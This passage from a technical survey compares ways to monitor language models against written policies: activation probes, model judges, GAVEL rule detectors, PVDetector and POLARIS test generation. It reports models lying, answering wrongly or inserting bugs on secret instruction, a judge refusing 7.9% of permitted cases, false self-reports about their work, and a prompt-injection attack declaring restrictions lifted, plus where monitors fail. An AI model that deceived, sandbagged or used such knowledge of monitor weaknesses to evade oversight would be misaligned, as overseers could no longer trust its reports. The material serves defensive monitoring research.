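| Same text with an opening note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased story | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| How strongly the model preferred its answer (no monitor) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

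The original computations gave the best result for every model, but their lead over the best altered copy was at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead was small enough to be due to chance. Changing the wording had a much larger effect, lowering results by between 0.07 and 0.10. Even the method in the last row, which uses only the probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run, came close to the trained monitors.

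The lead was often larger in the roughly 15% of test cases where paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint made a difference. All the methods did worse on these cases. The answer probabilities scored up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases, while the monitors with the original computations did best for all four models. The model's answer in these cases probably depends on small details of how it processes the text, so an almost identical copy can be misleading.

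A second task gave similar results. An agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change, and a note hidden in the data falsely claimed that a human reviewer had already approved it. With Qwen3-14B, the monitor reached 0.94 with the original computations and 0.93 with the best altered copy. With Gemma-4-12B, it reached 0.80 and 0.79, and the answer probabilities alone reached 0.82, though that lead could be due to chance. The larger models almost always accepted or almost always rejected the changes, so the researchers couldn't use them for this task.

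A separate test showed that the monitors could use internal information, despite the small differences. The researchers either added a random list of numbers to the model's activations or subtracted it, which left no trace in the text. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases. Gao's argument doesn't cover this test, because after the outside change the activations were no longer a function of the text alone.

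All three altered copies still gave the monitor activations from the same model, so the study doesn't show that a separate text classifier would do as well. The study is also about how a model reacts to hints, which is usually harder to judge than whether a text breaks a policy. Whether a customer has asked for instructions to copy a card depends on the conversation and the policy, so I expect the original run to matter even less for policy checks. Activations from a second run would give almost the same accuracy, so an operator would use the original ones mainly because they already exist.

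### How well model judges apply a written policy

A model judge can start using a new policy as soon as someone writes it into the prompt, but it may not apply the policy correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations on subjects such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the judge has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

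The easiest policies contain about 16 rules that the judge can apply one by one. Some are distractors, rules that relate to the conversation's topic but that nothing in the conversation breaks. The next level has about 29 rules and adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn permitted behaviour into a violation. The hardest level has about 33 rules and rewrites everything using an invented framework with its own concepts, so a judge can't rely on what it learned in training about common safety rules.

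The table shows how often two models listed exactly the right rules. OpenAI designed the model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B to apply policies that the user supplies.

| Judge and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
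| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the judges would serve an operator who only needs to know whether an exchange breaks any rule. A typical conversation breaks about six rules, and a judge that misses one of them gets no credit. If a judge assessed each of 16 rules independently with 96% accuracy, it would get the whole list right in only 52% of conversations. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's 35.3% on policies with 29 rules corresponds to about 96% accuracy per rule, so much of the drop between the first two levels could come from the policies getting longer. The result for the invented frameworks corresponds to about 94% per rule, so the judge seems to have made more mistakes per rule on those.

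Zhang and colleagues found that judges often applied an exception because one phrase matched, and overlooked context that ruled it out. If the bank's policy allowed more detail for fraud investigators, a judge might apply that exception to a customer who had seen an investigator on television. On the easiest policies, a common mistake was to react to a keyword without checking who was making the claim. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. Judges can therefore make some of the same mistakes as a word filter, even though they cost far more.

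GPT-5.5 did better on the harder policies when it reasoned for longer. On a more lenient measure, which allows a few mistakes in long lists, its score rose by 5.5 points for exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points for invented frameworks, but barely changed for separate rules. An operator who wants exceptions applied well may therefore have to accept slower and more expensive checks on every message.

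GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the cases when it had the whole policy, and the scores don't include these cases. In a system like Databricks', which blocks a message whenever it can't interpret the judge's reply, a refusal could stop a permitted exchange.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models voted on each label. Human experts checked only random samples, where they agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. The researchers removed the cases the experts disputed, but similar cases probably remain among those nobody checked.

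Cisneros-Velarde's benchmark is smaller, and it is closer to the bank's problem because it covers only requests. It has nine policies that a technology company might set, with 25 requests for each. About 53% of the requests are permitted, and many of these resemble violations in wording or subject. A judge's answer to a forbidden request counts as correct only if it names the right policy.

The best of six open models, gpt-oss-120B, scored 55.1%, while a check that approved every request would score about 53%. Similar overall scores can come from very different behavior. gpt-oss-120B named the right policy for just over half of the violations, but it wrongly flagged almost half of the permitted requests. Two models tied for second at 53.3%, and one of them, Gemma 3 1B, approved almost everything. It identified the right policy in fewer than 1% of all requests, although 47% were violations.

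Asking about one policy at a time made most of the models worse. Asked this way, Llama 3.1 8B flagged every permitted request as breaking at least one policy. Each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly answered "yes" to 10% of questions about permitted requests, and the errors were independent, asking nine questions would flag 61% of those requests. In *SafePyramid*, by contrast, checking one rule at a time made GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B much better at handling exceptions. That model was built for the task, and the researchers had already gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each question.

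The wording of the question mattered as well. Cisneros-Velarde had the models write out the steps needed to fulfil a request, then asked whether those steps were associated with the forbidden action. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 53.3%, which is still no better than approving everything. The models in this benchmark are small or medium-sized, so the results are little evidence of how the strongest judges would perform. They do show that a company can't assume a cheap judge will follow its policy just because the policy is in the prompt.

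Neither benchmark tested probes, so the results don't show that a probe would do better. A probe has no prompt where a policy could be written. To make an exception for fraud investigators, the bank would have to label the probe's training examples to reflect that exception.

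## How is a written policy turned into probes?

Developers turn a policy into a probe by choosing examples. They can train one probe for a whole category, such as cybercrime, or several detectors for narrower elements, such as telling someone to click a link, and combine their results with a logical rule.

A single category probe is simpler to build, but its training texts usually have much more in common than the forbidden behaviour. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that was trained on hate speech and flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. A category probe also needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

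### Building a rule from narrow elements

GAVEL follows a practice from computer security, where defenders share written detection rules for tools such as Snort and YARA. Its rules combine "cognitive elements", recognisable units of a model's behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 23 elements: seven instructions to the user (such as to buy or click something), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as making threats or posing as a human) and seven topics (such as taxation).

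Developers first need example texts for each element. For threats, these are short sentences such as "You will regret this unless you pay me." In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, and the detector was trained on 300 samples per element.

Next, the model to be monitored revises each text under a prompt to think about the element, and the software records the activations of the tokens it generates. The researchers got less accurate detectors when they fed in the sentences directly or asked for a revision without naming the element, in this case threats.

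GAVEL uses activations from the attention part of each layer, which brings in information from other tokens. For each token, it joins the activations from consecutive middle and later layers into one long list. Average recall was 95.5% with attention activations and 82.3% with activations from the other main part of each layer.

A single detector, a small recurrent network, then learns to recognise all 23 elements. It processes tokens in order, carrying information forward from one to the next, and gives each token a score between 0 and 1 for every element. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a token can show several elements at once. Each training text illustrates only one element, but 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected contained tokens with more than one.

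For each element, the software records whether any of the last *N* tokens showed it. In most of the experiments, *N* covered the whole conversation. A Boolean rule combines these records using AND, OR and NOT, and names an action to take if the result is true. The software can stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared text, or alter its activations to steer it away from the behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the detection but none of these actions.

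An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can use a graded score instead. For a rule that requires *k* elements with detector outputs *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the score is their geometric mean:

*S* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

The rule for tax scams is "threatens AND concerns taxation". An ordinary question about a tax return might score 0.98 for taxation and 0.02 for threats. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.14, while a plain average would be 0.50. One missing element therefore keeps the combined score low, even when the others score high.

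Operators can write new rules from existing elements without retraining the detector. Adding a new element requires new examples and retraining. Operators can reuse the example texts for any model, but they must collect activations and train a detector for each one.

### One rule and two emails

GAVEL's rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening malicious links, is:

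creates content AND (tells someone to click OR tells someone to provide something OR concerns personal information)

Suppose one user asks for an email telling bank customers that their accounts are locked and they must click a link and enter their card number. Another user, who owns a bookshop, asks for an email inviting subscribers to click through to the autumn sale.

| Element | Scam email | Bookshop email |
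|---|---|---|
| Creates content | Yes | Yes |
| Tells someone to click | Yes | Yes |
| Tells someone to provide something | Yes | No |
| Concerns personal information | Yes | No |
| Satisfies the rule? | Yes | Yes |

Both emails satisfy the rule because it has no element for deception. If we added "AND deceives someone", the rule would no longer cover the bookshop's email. The new element would be harder to apply to an email from a real bank, which might look much like the scam. The two would differ in who is sending them and why, and the request might not reveal either.

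Probes often do badly on such cases. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with a similar topic and form. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on the full set of matched pairs.

Yet GAVEL raised almost no false alarms on 500 permitted conversations related to phishing. Perhaps few of them included an email with a link. The detector may also have learned to recognise only the pushy instructions typical of scams, rather than every instruction to click. In that case, the rule would work better than a reader would expect from its wording, but the reader could no longer use the wording to understand why it raised an alarm.

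The plain-language version of a rule can also differ from the formula the software runs. Rozenfeld and colleagues' plain-language phishing rule mentions telling someone to "grant" something, which in their list means giving permissions or access. The formula instead uses the element for providing information. An email asking the victim to approve remote access to a computer would satisfy the plain-language rule, but it might not satisfy the formula if it contained no link and no personal information.

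### Elements far apart in a conversation

Suppose a customer asks an assistant for a birthday poem and, 5,000 tokens later, asks how to reset her password. The assistant tells her to click "Forgot password". If the window covers the whole conversation, the phishing rule triggers an alarm, because the poem counts as created content and the advice counts as an instruction to click. With a 500-token window, the rule would not trigger an alarm, because the poem would fall outside the window.

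But some violations develop slowly. The rule for romance scams requires emotional engagement, an instruction or a mention of payment, and either trust-building or posing as a human. A scammer might have the model exchange compliments with a victim for 10,000 tokens before it asks for a gift card. A 500-token window could miss the connection between the compliments and the request. Each rule should probably have its own window, short for phishing emails and long for romance scams.

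A long window has the same weakness as taking the highest token score, because every extra token is another chance for a mistake. Rules with many alternatives also add chances for a mistake. The romance rule accepts any of eight elements as its instruction or mention of payment. If each were wrongly detected in 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, 7.7% would meet this part of the rule. The other two conditions would rule out many of these conversations, but each required condition is also another chance to miss a real case. A detector that caught each of three required elements 95% of the time would catch all three only 86% of the time, again assuming independence.

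### How well GAVEL worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse: phishing, malicious database commands, reinforcing delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, and three kinds of scam (tax, romance and online shopping). GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, each 7 to 18 exchanges long, and GPT-5 checked them. Each category had 150 conversations with misuse, 50 of which were used to set thresholds, and 500 permitted conversations on related subjects. For racism, the permitted conversations included questions about the history of particular ethnic groups.

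The table gives results with Mistral-7B as the monitored model. The category classifier also uses activations but learns each kind of misuse as a whole. Llama Guard 4 is a text classifier from Meta.

| Method | Average AUROC | False positives on related conversations, average | False positives on phishing-related conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | Under 1% | 0% |
| Category classifier | 0.97 | 7% | 35% |
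| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 3% | 0% |

GAVEL and the category classifier differ little in average AUROC, but the difference in false alarms on phishing would matter a great deal to an operator. However, the category classifier was trained on 9,000 malicious conversations and no permitted ones. An operator would normally include permitted conversations on the same subjects, which might prevent many of these false alarms. Llama Guard 4 was also at a disadvantage, because it covers a standard list of harms and nobody had adapted it to these nine categories.

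GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations. It raised false alarms on 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, compared with 3% for the category classifier. On DialogueSum, a collection of everyday conversations, the rates were 0.8% for GAVEL and 0% for the classifier.

The rules themselves may explain some of these alarms. The rule against election propaganda is "creates content AND concerns electoral politics", so a school essay about voting systems satisfies it. UltraChat probably contains many requests for essays and articles, whereas people rarely ask for them in everyday conversation.

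### What synthetic conversations can show

The synthetic test shows that a detector trained on isolated sentences can find the same elements in long dialogues. It also lets the researchers compare several methods on the same material. They could create 500 permitted conversations close to each kind of misuse, which would be hard to collect from real users.

GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. If it always makes scammers threaten people in similar phrases, a detector could score well by learning its style and still miss real scammers, who may be vaguer or make spelling mistakes. The test also can't measure how often each kind of misuse occurs in real traffic, or therefore what share of alarms would be correct. Even zero false alarms in 500 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%.

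Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried three outside datasets, using a language-model tool to write the elements and rules from a description of each. Recall was 97% for political risk, and 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech. For phishing it was only 76%, compared with about 95% on the researchers' own phishing conversations. Both the data and the rules had changed, so either could have caused the drop. They report no false positive rates for these datasets, and a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

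Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4 as a model judge. The two performed similarly on plain violations. When the researchers surrounded the harmful content with unrelated chatter, GPT-4's recall on phishing fell from 98% to 55%, while GAVEL's stayed above 90%. They attribute the difference to GAVEL's use of activations. GAVEL's long window may be just as important, because an element counts once it has appeared, however much harmless text surrounds it. The same window could cause false alarms in long harmless conversations.

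Another test covered deceptive marketing, using a model instructed to promote a particular medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. The GAVEL rule was "concerns healthcare AND (deceives OR promotes) AND (builds trust OR plays a role)". GAVEL detected 73% of 250 deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged one of 100 permitted ones. GPT-4 detected 24% and wrongly flagged none of the permitted ones.

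This result fits the idea that activations are most useful when a violation leaves few traces in the text. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer judge might do better. The comparison would also be uneven if the monitored model was given the secret instructions and GPT-4 was given only the conversation.

### Learning a rule from matched examples

Some methods learn a rule directly from pairs of examples, one that breaks it and one that doesn't. The closer the two are in other ways, the less a probe can rely on irrelevant differences.

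*AASE* (2026), a report from Google, describes a technique called Activation Policy Compliance for enforcing a company's own policies. It uses paired examples to separate policy violations from differences in topic and style. For a bank that forbids investment advice, a good pair might be "What is an index fund?" and "Which index fund should I buy?" Both mention index funds, so a probe can't separate them by topic. The report gives AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three company policies, which are too few to show how the method would handle long policies with many exceptions.

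Writing the pairs can take a lot of work. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) split policies into separate rules and had GPT-4o write prompts for each rule, with one response that follows the rule and one that breaks it. Developers can also split a policy this way to write test prompts.

Rachmil and colleagues' detector learns mainly from the responses that follow the rules. It measures how much the activations of these responses normally vary, and flags any exchange that is unusually far from their average. If *x* is an exchange's activation at its last token and *μ* is the average for permitted exchanges, the score is

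*s* = ‖*W*(*x* − *μ*)‖

The vertical bars mean the length of the resulting list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. *W* rescales the activations so that permitted exchanges vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. If permitted exchanges typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 10 in another, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first direction but only 0.5 in the second. This approach suits policies that people can break in more ways than anyone could list, but an unusual permitted exchange may also be far from the average.

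The researchers tested the method on the hand-made conversations from *DynaGuard*, using F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. It scored 86.0% with the best of five models. A single linear probe for all policies scored 63.8%, and twelve linear probes, one for each policy category, scored 44.7%. Each of the twelve had only 80 generated examples to learn from, so an operator who splits a policy among many probes needs enough examples for each one.

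### Putting the policy into the prompt

Many operators already include their policy in the system prompt, the instructions a model processes before each conversation. The model's activations could then reflect whether a request conflicts with the policy, and a probe could detect the conflict.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, tried this with an assistant that may only discuss recipes. They put 30 permitted requests, such as how to make a cake, and 30 forbidden ones, such as a reason to recycle, through the model with the same system prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the permitted requests from the average for the forbidden ones, using each request's last token. The difference *v* gives a score for any new request with activation *h*:

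score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

This is a linear probe whose weights come from a subtraction instead of repeated adjustments. The software combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two groups.

The researchers then tested prompt injections, texts written to make a model ignore its instructions. In one attack, they told the recipe assistant that its mission was complete and its restrictions no longer applied, then asked about recycling. The assistant answered, but also wrote that recycling was outside its original role. Across three models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of each kind of attack and wrongly flagged 0.34% to 2.68% of permitted requests.

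These figures come from relatively easy cases. Before adding any attacks, Wang and colleagues kept only the permitted requests that the assistant had accepted and the forbidden ones it had refused, which removed cases where the assistant had misunderstood its policy. General-knowledge questions are also easy to distinguish from questions about recipes. A harder test used a factory assistant that may read data but not change it. PVDetector again missed no attacks but wrongly flagged 3.67% of permitted requests.

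PVDetector may partly detect that the model is about to refuse. The researchers found that the difference *v* made the words "sorry", "cannot", "outside" and "irrelevant" more likely. This could explain why the probe for the recipe assistant also worked fairly well on a travel assistant, although with one model it missed about a quarter of one kind of attack. A probe that depends on the model's judgement will probably repeat the model's mistakes about the policy.

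### Asking the model to classify the request

In prompted probing, software adds an instruction after the user's message, and the probe uses the activations that follow. For example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question about biological information to prompts. Tillman and Mossing showed in 2025 that such instructions helped probes on GPT-4o handle unfamiliar data, but they did not establish which part of the instruction helped.

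In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared different instructions on three models. They trained linear probes to detect malicious requests and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The software processed each instruction on a temporary branch of the model's stored computations, so the instruction didn't affect the model's answer. The table shows how much each instruction changed the average AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding none.

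| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Naming the criterion made almost no difference to how well the probes ranked requests. On Llama and Gemma, asking for a meaningless "A" or "B" helped about as much as asking whether the request was malicious. Naming the criterion did help at a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, except on Qwen. David and Fomin describe the measurement at that threshold as noisy.

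Meaningless labels can help because the probe learns what counts as malicious from its training data. The instruction seems to make the model represent the difference between malicious and harmless requests more consistently. Without an instruction, the direction in Gemma's activations that separated the two varied between datasets. Adding the instruction raised the probe's AUROC on sources left out of training from 0.74 to 0.93.

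The same may not be true of a company's own rules. Models learn a lot about malicious requests in training, but not that a particular company's recruiting assistant mustn't discuss taxes. An instruction that states such a rule might therefore help more than one that only asks for a classification.

### Does the probe respond to the rule?

A simple way to test whether a detector uses the rule is to change the rule and leave everything else the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this with probes and text classifiers in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400 days. A classifier correctly flagged the violation, but it still flagged the case when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it.

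Deleting, shuffling or replacing the rules left accuracy unchanged for every probe and safety classifier tested, which the researchers call rule blindness. Some of the classifiers never receive the rules, so changing them could have no effect. But one classifier designed to apply supplied policies correctly located the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, and its verdict still barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour.

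Ordinary tests can hide this problem. In four of seven public sets of compliance cases, a model that only counted words, without using the policy, could separate most violations from permitted cases. Its AUROC on the *DynaGuard* test set was 0.982. A high score on that test set, including the 86.0% that Rachmil and colleagues report, is therefore weak evidence that a detector applies the written policy.

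Sadhu and colleagues built a test that can be solved only by considering the rule and the case together. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and another requires it to keep data for at least a year. Keeping data for 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while deleting it after 60 days does the opposite. All the fast detectors did poorly on this test, but models that reasoned step by step could handle it. A linear probe can succeed only if the language model has already computed whether the case breaks the rule. The researchers ran most of the experiments with their own probe on a model with only one billion parameters, and a larger model might do more of this computation before it answers.

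Wang and colleagues believe that PVDetector recognises conflicts between requests and policies, but their main experiments can't confirm this because they varied the requests while keeping each assistant's policy fixed. A better test would be to give the recipe assistant permission to discuss recycling and check whether PVDetector's score for the same recycling question falls.

If a company raises its data retention limit from 90 days to 500, editing the system prompt may not change what its probe flags. The company would have to retrain the probe. Even GAVEL would need retraining unless it already had an element for data kept longer than 500 days.

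## What can test prompts show about whether a system follows its policy?

A test prompt, which some sources also call a probe, needs an expected behaviour and a rule for scoring the answer. Three tests for the recruiting assistant that mustn't give tax advice might look like this.

| Test prompt | Expected behaviour | Failure if |
|---|---|---|
| "Would I pay less tax if I took my bonus in January?" | Decline the tax question | The answer recommends a date or estimates a saving |
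| "What should I think about before I accept the offer?" | Answer without tax advice | The answer includes tax advice |
| "Is the advertised salary before tax?" | Answer | The assistant declines, or a check blocks the answer |

The third test is necessary because an assistant that declined every question would pass the first two.

Operators send test prompts through the complete system, with its instructions, filters and probes in place, before launch and again after each change. A pass shows that the whole system behaved correctly, but not which part was responsible. If the model declines the bonus question by itself, the operator can't tell whether the probe would have caught it unless the software also logs the probe's score. Test prompts also can't prevent violations during use, such as the system giving a real candidate tax advice.

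### From a clause to a test

People who write tests by hand tend to cover the rules that come to mind first. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes POLARIS, software that generates tests from a policy's text so that an operator can trace each test to a clause. The idea comes from software engineering, where developers derive tests from a specification of what a program should do.

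One of their examples starts from the clause "Do not compromise the privacy of others." A language model first picks out who acts (a user), the action (compromise) and its object (privacy). If a clause contains several prohibitions, such as a ban on distributing drugs or firearms, the model splits it into separate rules. It then writes each rule as a logical formula:

∀*p* ∀*x* ∀*y* (User(*x*) ∧ Person(*y*) ∧ Privacy(*p*, *y*)) → F(Compromise(*x*, *p*))

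The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "implies", and F marks an action as forbidden. In words, if *x* is a user, *y* is a person and *p* is something private to *y*, then *x* must not compromise *p*.

To turn the formulas into situations to test, POLARIS joins the people, things and actions from all of them into one graph. It merges points with similar meanings, such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds links that the policy leaves unstated. In the example, the model links privacy to medical records, and medical records to unauthorised access. POLARIS then takes random walks of eight steps through the graph, and each walk outlines a violation.

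Finally, a language model turns the outline into a request with a harmless-sounding setting. In this example, someone wants to get into a neighbour's hospital records without consent and says it is for a research project. The system is expected to refuse. An operator could count a response as a failure if it gives any method of getting in, but allow it to explain how researchers apply for records lawfully.

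The policy clause protects "others", but the formula doesn't require *x* and *y* to be different people, so it also forbids a user from revealing her own medical history. A test based on this formula would penalise a system for helping her write a memoir about her illness.

Lu and colleagues checked the translation in two ways. A model judge rated an average of 92% of the formulas as logically correct across 13 policy sources, with a low of 78% for Chinese rules on synthetic media. To check the earlier step, which picks out the parts of a clause, two experts labelled 50 clauses, and the software's labels exactly matched theirs 84.7% of the time. The software also discards formulas that are badly formed or inconsistent, which Lu and colleagues believe almost eliminates the effect of the remaining errors. But the privacy formula is well formed and consistent, so it would pass such a filter.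 Someone who knows the policy would have to compare the formula with the clause to catch this kind of error.

### What the generated tests found

The researchers used policies from nine AI companies and prohibitions from four Chinese regulations. Generating 28,660 test prompts took less than five hours and cost about $71, so an operator could afford a new set after every change to a policy.

POLARIS covered 100% of the clauses, while an existing set of test prompts called MaliciousInstruct covered only 46% of OpenAI's. A clause counts as covered if at least one request violates it, and one request is little evidence about a broad rule. Some requests also don't test the clause they were written for. The paper's example for Mistral's ban on extracting content from its products by unapproved methods is a question about counterfeit money. Using logic raised the share of requests that matched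 the policies by only four percentage points, from 88.9% when a language model wrote them directly from the policy text to 92.9%.

Lu and colleagues then sent the prompts to small open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Mistral-7B failed 13,722 times on the POLARIS prompts and 2,850 times on the best of the existing sets. Counting failures instead of measuring their rate suits the researchers' aim of finding as many faults as possible, but a larger set of prompts can produce more failures even if each prompt is no better at exposing faults. The researchers matched the number of prompts only when comparing POLARIS with a rival method that also generates its own.

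The counts also depend on which model scores the answers. When Gemma-7B answered the POLARIS prompts, Llama Guard 3 counted 1,264 failures and a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, counted 5,492. The gap was larger for Llama-2's answers to the rival method's prompts, where the HarmBench classifier counted 11,055 failures and GPT-5-mini counted 20. Before comparing two systems, an operator should have people label a sample of the answers and check the scoring model against those labels.

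All the prompts asked for something forbidden, so the results don't show how often the models would have refused permitted requests. Each prompt was also a single message, so the tests couldn't detect violations that develop over a whole conversation. The rules came from many organisations, so a model that failed did something one of their policies forbids, but not necessarily something its own developer's policy forbids.

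### Asking about a rule and testing it

An operator can also ask an assistant about its policy. "Are you allowed to give tax advice?" is a direct test prompt, and the question about the January bonus is an indirect one. An assistant might answer "no" to the first and still give tax advice in response to the second.

The Cloud Security Alliance's library of 20 prompts applies this comparison to what AI systems disclose about themselves, such as their values, known biases and the people their developers consulted. The prompts are of five types: direct prompts, indirect prompts, prompts that apply pressure (for example by demanding a yes or no), prompts that test whether the system stops once it has finished a task, and prompts about things the system can't know. A person reads each answer and assigns it one of five signals: explicit, implicit, evasion, contradiction or null.

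Rui Soares, who wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's article about the library, ran the prompts on Claude and Gemini and rated the answers himself. Direct and indirect prompts about the same attribute produced different signals in 5 of 9 comparisons, but he doesn't list the comparisons.

If we treat the comparisons as independent and randomly chosen, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that show a difference runs from 21% to 86%, so differences could be fairly unusual or very common. The comparisons were probably not independent, since they involved only two systems and one rater.

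Different signals also don't always mean that a system behaves differently from what it claims. A direct question invites an explicit statement, while an indirect prompt is meant to bring out values in how the system handles a task, so an "implicit" rating is a natural result. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and Soares reports no repeated runs that would show how often the same prompt gets different signals.

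At least one of Soares's published ratings rests on a factual mistake. In response to a prompt about its version, Gemini gave the version as Gemini 3 Flash, released on December 17, 2025. Soares rated this as a contradiction because he believed that no such model existed. Google had released it on that date, as Woodward (2025) announced in *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app*. Soares also criticised Gemini's response to the next prompt, partly for citing the same version.

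The library's strict rule that no system may rate its own answers can't prevent a human error like this one, but a second rater or a quick search might have prevented it. The nine comparisons show that the two kinds of prompt can give different signals, and they suggest cases worth repeating. They can't support an estimate of how often the signals differ, or a ranking of Claude and Gemini.

### Questions after the answer

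An operator can prepare a fixed set of questions to ask after the system responds, rather than writing the original request. Software then scores the replies to those questions to judge the earlier response.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this method to detect lies, which they defined as false answers to questions that the model normally gets right. After each answer, they asked 48 yes-or-no questions: 24 about lying, 10 about unrelated facts, and 14 that were ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question separately, resetting the conversation to the original answer each time so that one reply couldn't influence the next. They then counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and scored the 48 numbers the way a linear probe scores an activation. The method needs only the replies, so it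 works on a model whose internals the operator can't access.

The researchers fitted the weights to answers GPT-3.5 gave when told either to lie or to tell the truth. On new questions, the method separated lies from truths almost perfectly. Its AUROC fell to 0.76 when the model lied to reach a goal, for example as a salesperson hiding a phone's short battery life. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised this to 0.74.

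The score seems to measure whether the model is disposed to lie, rather than whether its last answer was false. It correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie in later answers. It could be high when the researchers had told the model to lie but it had not yet answered anything, and low after a real lie if they then told it to be truthful. When they replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the score stayed low.

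This limits the method's use for checking a policy. The recruiting assistant's tax advice was correct, so a lie detector should not flag it. To detect policy violations, an operator would have to fit new weights to replies that follow answers labelled as breaking or respecting the policy, and the method might not work as well.

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used similar questions to predict whether a language model's answers were right. They put about 50 questions to the model, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and fitted a linear model that used the probability of a "yes" to each as input. On school maths problems, the linear model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini.

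Some copies of the models also received secret instructions to answer wrongly or put bugs in code. The follow-up questions identified the copies told to answer wrongly with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. But a baseline that used the models' output probabilities instead of the questions reached 85% and 90%, so the questions added little. They helped more with the buggy code, where accuracy was 99% and 100%, compared with 95% and 88% for the baseline. The wrong-answer experiment used only three harmful and three helpful instructions, so part of what the linear model learned may be specific to those instructions.

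Asking one direct question may be simpler than asking 50 indirect ones, but how well it works depends on the model. GPT-3.5 never admitted to lying when Pacchiardi and colleagues asked, "Did you just lie?" More recent models can do better. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers on subjects censored in China. When asked to classify their own answers as true or false, these models did almost as well as an uncensored model. Activation probes trained on unrelated data had similar accuracy and needed less computation. Such probes are not always reliable, though. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations.

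The wording around a question can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported feeling better after researchers changed a tool's description to suggest relief, although the change had no bearing on the task. Models also make false claims about their own work. In a small experiment in *Logical AI OS* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters had to correct faults in its answers and report on each correction. It claimed that a 438-character answer exceeded the required 501 characters. Software can count characters without asking the model. For rules that need judgement, an operator should compare the model's replies with human labels before relying on them.

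### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the recruiting assistant passes 300 tests in a row. If each test has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 300 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or more would produce 300 straight passes less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

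For *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

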